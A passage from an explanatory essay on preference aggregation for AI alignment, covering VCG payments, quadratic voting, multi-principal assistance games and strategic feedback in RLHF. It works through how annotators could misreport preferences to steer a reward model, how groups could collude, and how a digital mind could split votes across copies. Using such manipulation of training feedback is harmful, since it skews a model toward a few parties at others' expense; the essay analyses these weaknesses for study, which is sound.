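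They argue informally that members of a group don't need to coordinate, as long as everyone knows the group sizes and the direction of the combined arrow. This seems to overestimate how much effort people will make, because one person's report barely moves an average over millions of people.

They also compare two alternatives. Taking the median of each weight separately is strategyproof in their model, but the majority then wins every dispute even when everyone is honest. Following a randomly chosen person is also strategyproof, and lets the minority win exactly 30 per cent of disputes. The usual objection to random selection is that it leaves too much to chance, especially for decisions about who lives or dies.

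*Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making* (2023) used Moral Machine data in which each respondent had made only 13 comparisons. This was too few to model individuals accurately, so the researchers fitted a model for each country and treated each country as a voter. A single model trained on everyone's answers appeared to favour majority opinions. This supports the concern about averaging honest answers, but the study did not test whether people would misreport their preferences.

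### Paying for the loss to others

Payments can make a rule strategyproof and still let the strength of preferences count. Suppose the residents can pay in a currency that is worth the same to all of them, so that paying 1 cancels a gain of 1. The system picks the option with the largest reported total, and each resident pays an amount equal to the loss that their report causes the others. This is the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) mechanism.

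Without resident 5, the system would pick A, and the neighbours would get 4 in total. With resident 5, it picks B and they get 0, so resident 5 pays 4. The neighbours pay nothing, because leaving out any one of them would not change the result. Resident 5 can get each option at a fixed price:

| Option | Worth to resident 5 | Payment | Left after payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 6 | 1.2 | 4.8 |
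| B | 10 | 4 | 6 |

Only the neighbours' reports determine these prices, and reporting honestly gets resident 5 the option that leaves them best off. The neighbours don't gain by exaggerating either. One who reported 7.1 for A would get A, but would pay 7 for something worth 1 to them.

However, the system can't give resident 5's payment to the neighbours. If it did, they could each report 2 for A instead of 1. B would still win, with 10 against 8.8 for C and 8 for A, but resident 5 would have to pay them 8 instead of 4. To keep everyone honest, the money has to go somewhere the neighbours' reports can't affect, so they lose A and get nothing in return.

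The mechanism also fails if people collude. If all four neighbours report 4 for A, A wins with 16. Leaving out any one of them would still give A 12 against 10 for B, so no single neighbour changes the result and none pays anything.

Unequal wealth is a problem even without collusion, because real payments measure willingness to pay. If resident 5 is poor, the neighbours may outbid resident 5 even though they care far less.

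*Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models* (2024) applies the same idea to language models. Several groups each report a reward model to a developer, who then trains a language model to maximise the groups' total welfare. Without payments, groups have a reason to misreport in most circumstances. A group can understate how much it likes one response so that the model more often produces responses the group likes better.

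Charging annotators for influence would be hard, since developers usually pay them. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) mentions schemes such as Bayesian truth serum, which use payments to encourage honest answers when nobody can check them directly. A bonus of a few dollars may persuade someone to answer carefully, but probably not someone who cares a lot about how the finished model behaves.

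### Quadratic voting

Quadratic voting, which the economist Glen Weyl helped develop, lets people buy v votes for v² dollars, so one vote costs 1 dollar, two cost 4 and ten cost 100.

Suppose a resident would pay s dollars to have their favourite of A and B instead of the other, and each vote raises its chance of winning by p. Then v votes are worth spv dollars and cost v². Buying slightly more adds value at a rate of sp per vote and cost at a rate of 2v, so the resident should stop when 2v = sp, which gives

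v = sp ÷ 2

The number of votes a resident buys is therefore proportional to s, the strength of the preference in dollars. If p is 0.02 and each of the four neighbours would pay 100 dollars for A, each buys one vote. Resident 5, who would pay 1,000 dollars for B, buys ten, and B wins ten to four. A neighbour who bought three votes would spend 9 dollars to improve A's chances by an amount worth only 6 dollars.

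The rising price is essential. If every vote cost 3 dollars, the neighbours would buy none, because a vote is worth only 2 dollars to each of them. Resident 5, to whom a vote is worth 20 dollars, would keep buying as long as each one improved B's chances.

This derivation assumes that p is the same for every voter. That may be roughly true in a large electorate, but not among five residents who can guess each other's votes. The four neighbours could agree to buy three votes each and win twelve to ten. Each would then get A, worth 100 dollars to them, for 9 dollars.

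People can also save money by splitting their purchases across accounts. If resident 5 were a digital mind with seven copies, the eight of them could buy ten votes in equal shares for $12.50 instead of $100. Quadratic voting therefore needs a reliable way to tell whether two accounts belong to the same party.

Someone who values each dollar a tenth as much as others do will buy ten times as many votes for the same strength of preference. Giving everyone the same number of tokens to spend across many decisions would prevent this, but it would also give everyone the same total influence, as broad normalisation does.

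Payments and quadratic voting discourage people from exaggerating their preferences, but neither can stop a fanatic who reports his honestly. In the earlier case of four people who like cake and a fifth who wants them beaten, the beating would leave the four worse off by a total of 44 units compared with getting cake. The fifth would have to pay 44 for something worth 10 to him, so he wouldn't buy it. But if the beating were worth 50 to him, he would report this honestly, pay the 44 and still come out ahead.

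### Learning from what people do

An AI system could also infer preferences from actions that require people to give something up, such as time or effort. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Critch and colleagues, 2020) studies a system that assists several people who may want very different things. The system infers what they want by observing them work towards their own goals.

Suppose a resident who prefers apples could get extra help worth 5 by pretending to prefer pears. The resident loses overall if pretending means gathering pears all season and missing apples worth 8, but gains if they gather so little fruit that they miss only 2. Fickinger and colleagues prove that people's work reveals their true preferences if they earn a large enough share of the rewards themselves. In such a setting, which they call "collegial", honest behaviour is each person's best strategy, no one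 is a dictator, and more than two outcomes remain possible. The method avoids the limits of Gibbard's theorem because people lose something by sending a false signal, as they do in methods that use payments.

Effort will become a less reliable measure of preference strength as AI systems do more of the work, because people will give up less by exaggerating their preferences. A resident with plenty of free time can also work for a cause more easily than one with two jobs, so effort has some of the same faults as money.

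### Strategic feedback in RLHF

In the usual form of RLHF, annotators can exaggerate only by choosing more consistently than their preferences would lead them to. Resident 5 already picks B over A almost every time, so has almost no room to exaggerate. But each neighbour, answering honestly, picks A over B only 73 per cent of the time. If the neighbours always picked A over both rivals, which would not contradict their true ranking, A would win about 80 per cent of its comparisons and overtake C as the response with the highest reward.

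Annotators have more room to manipulate methods that estimate each person's preferences separately. Kleine Buening and colleagues give an example that we can describe with two annotators, one who cares only about brevity and one who cares only about warmth. Response a scores ½ on each quality, while b scores ¾ on brevity and 0 on warmth. If both annotators report honestly, a wins with a total of 1 to b's ¾. If the first annotator pretends to dislike warmth as much as they like brevity, a's total falls to ½ and b wins, raising that annotator's utility from ½ to ¾. A similar lie works against MaxMin-RLHF, because claiming to hate a response makes the liar look like the worst-off person.

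One annotator can do much more damage than this in the worst case. Suppose 100 annotators each weakly prefer response a, while one gets a tiny benefit from response b. Response b also has a great deal of some quality that nobody cares about. If that one annotator claims to care about the quality as strongly as the method allows, the claim outweighs the 100 honest reports. The system then picks b, and total welfare falls from near its maximum to almost nothing. This requires an irrelevant quality that favours the liar's response, but the features that language models use may well include such qualities.

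Preventing all such lies can also reduce total welfare. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that with k annotators, the worst-case welfare of any strategyproof method is at most 1/k of the best possible. Suppose five annotators each have a different favourite response, worth 1 to them and almost nothing to the others, and all five value the same second choice at almost 1. Picking the second choice gives a total of almost 5, while following any one annotator gives about 1.

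One proposed method is nearly strategyproof if the system can adjust each feature of its behaviour independently. It estimates every annotator's weights, takes the median for each feature, and chooses cautiously where the estimates are uncertain. The possible gain from lying shrinks as each annotator supplies more comparisons. The proof that the method also comes close to the best total assumes that the median is close to the average, which isn't true when a minority has intense preferences. If 80 per cent of annotators give a feature a weight of −1 and 20 per cent give it 10, the average is 1.2 but the median is −1, however many annotators take part. These results are all mathematical, so they don't show how often such problems occur in practice.

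Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, reach a more favourable conclusion about ordinary RLHF. They assume that utilities are weighted sums of known features and that the training questions resemble those the system will later face. If annotators always choose the response they prefer, the trained model has the same effect on everyone's welfare as picking an annotator at random for each question and following that person's choice, which is a strategyproof procedure. But the result applies to a model that chooses between responses with the probabilities its rewards imply. A system that always produces the response with the highest reward follows Borda's rule, which people can manipulate by ranking a strong rival to their favourite last.

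Even the truthful version ignores the strength of preferences. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that its welfare, measured as the improvement over a coin toss, can be an arbitrarily small fraction of the best possible. The worst cases involve a few people with very strong preferences and a large majority that weakly disagrees, as with the residents. If the choice is between A and B, following a random resident leads to B 20 per cent of the time, and the expected total is 5.2, compared with 7 for a coin toss.

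The researchers also calculated the loss for real people's choices about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and language-model responses (from 2,387 annotators). The loss was limited because those populations did not contain such an intense minority. This is encouraging, but the researchers estimated preference strength from choices, which hardly distinguish a strong preference from an extreme one. They also took the choices as given, so the results don't cover what people would do if they had a reason to lie.

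*Aligning to Illusions* (2026) gives some reason to doubt that casual annotators would plan elaborate lies. Fifty people recruited online compared pairs of AI responses, and the researchers secretly swapped four of each person's choices. Thirty-nine noticed none of the swaps. People who pay so little attention to their answers are probably not trying to steer the model with them. An organised group with a strong interest in the result would presumably be more careful and could also recruit more annotators.
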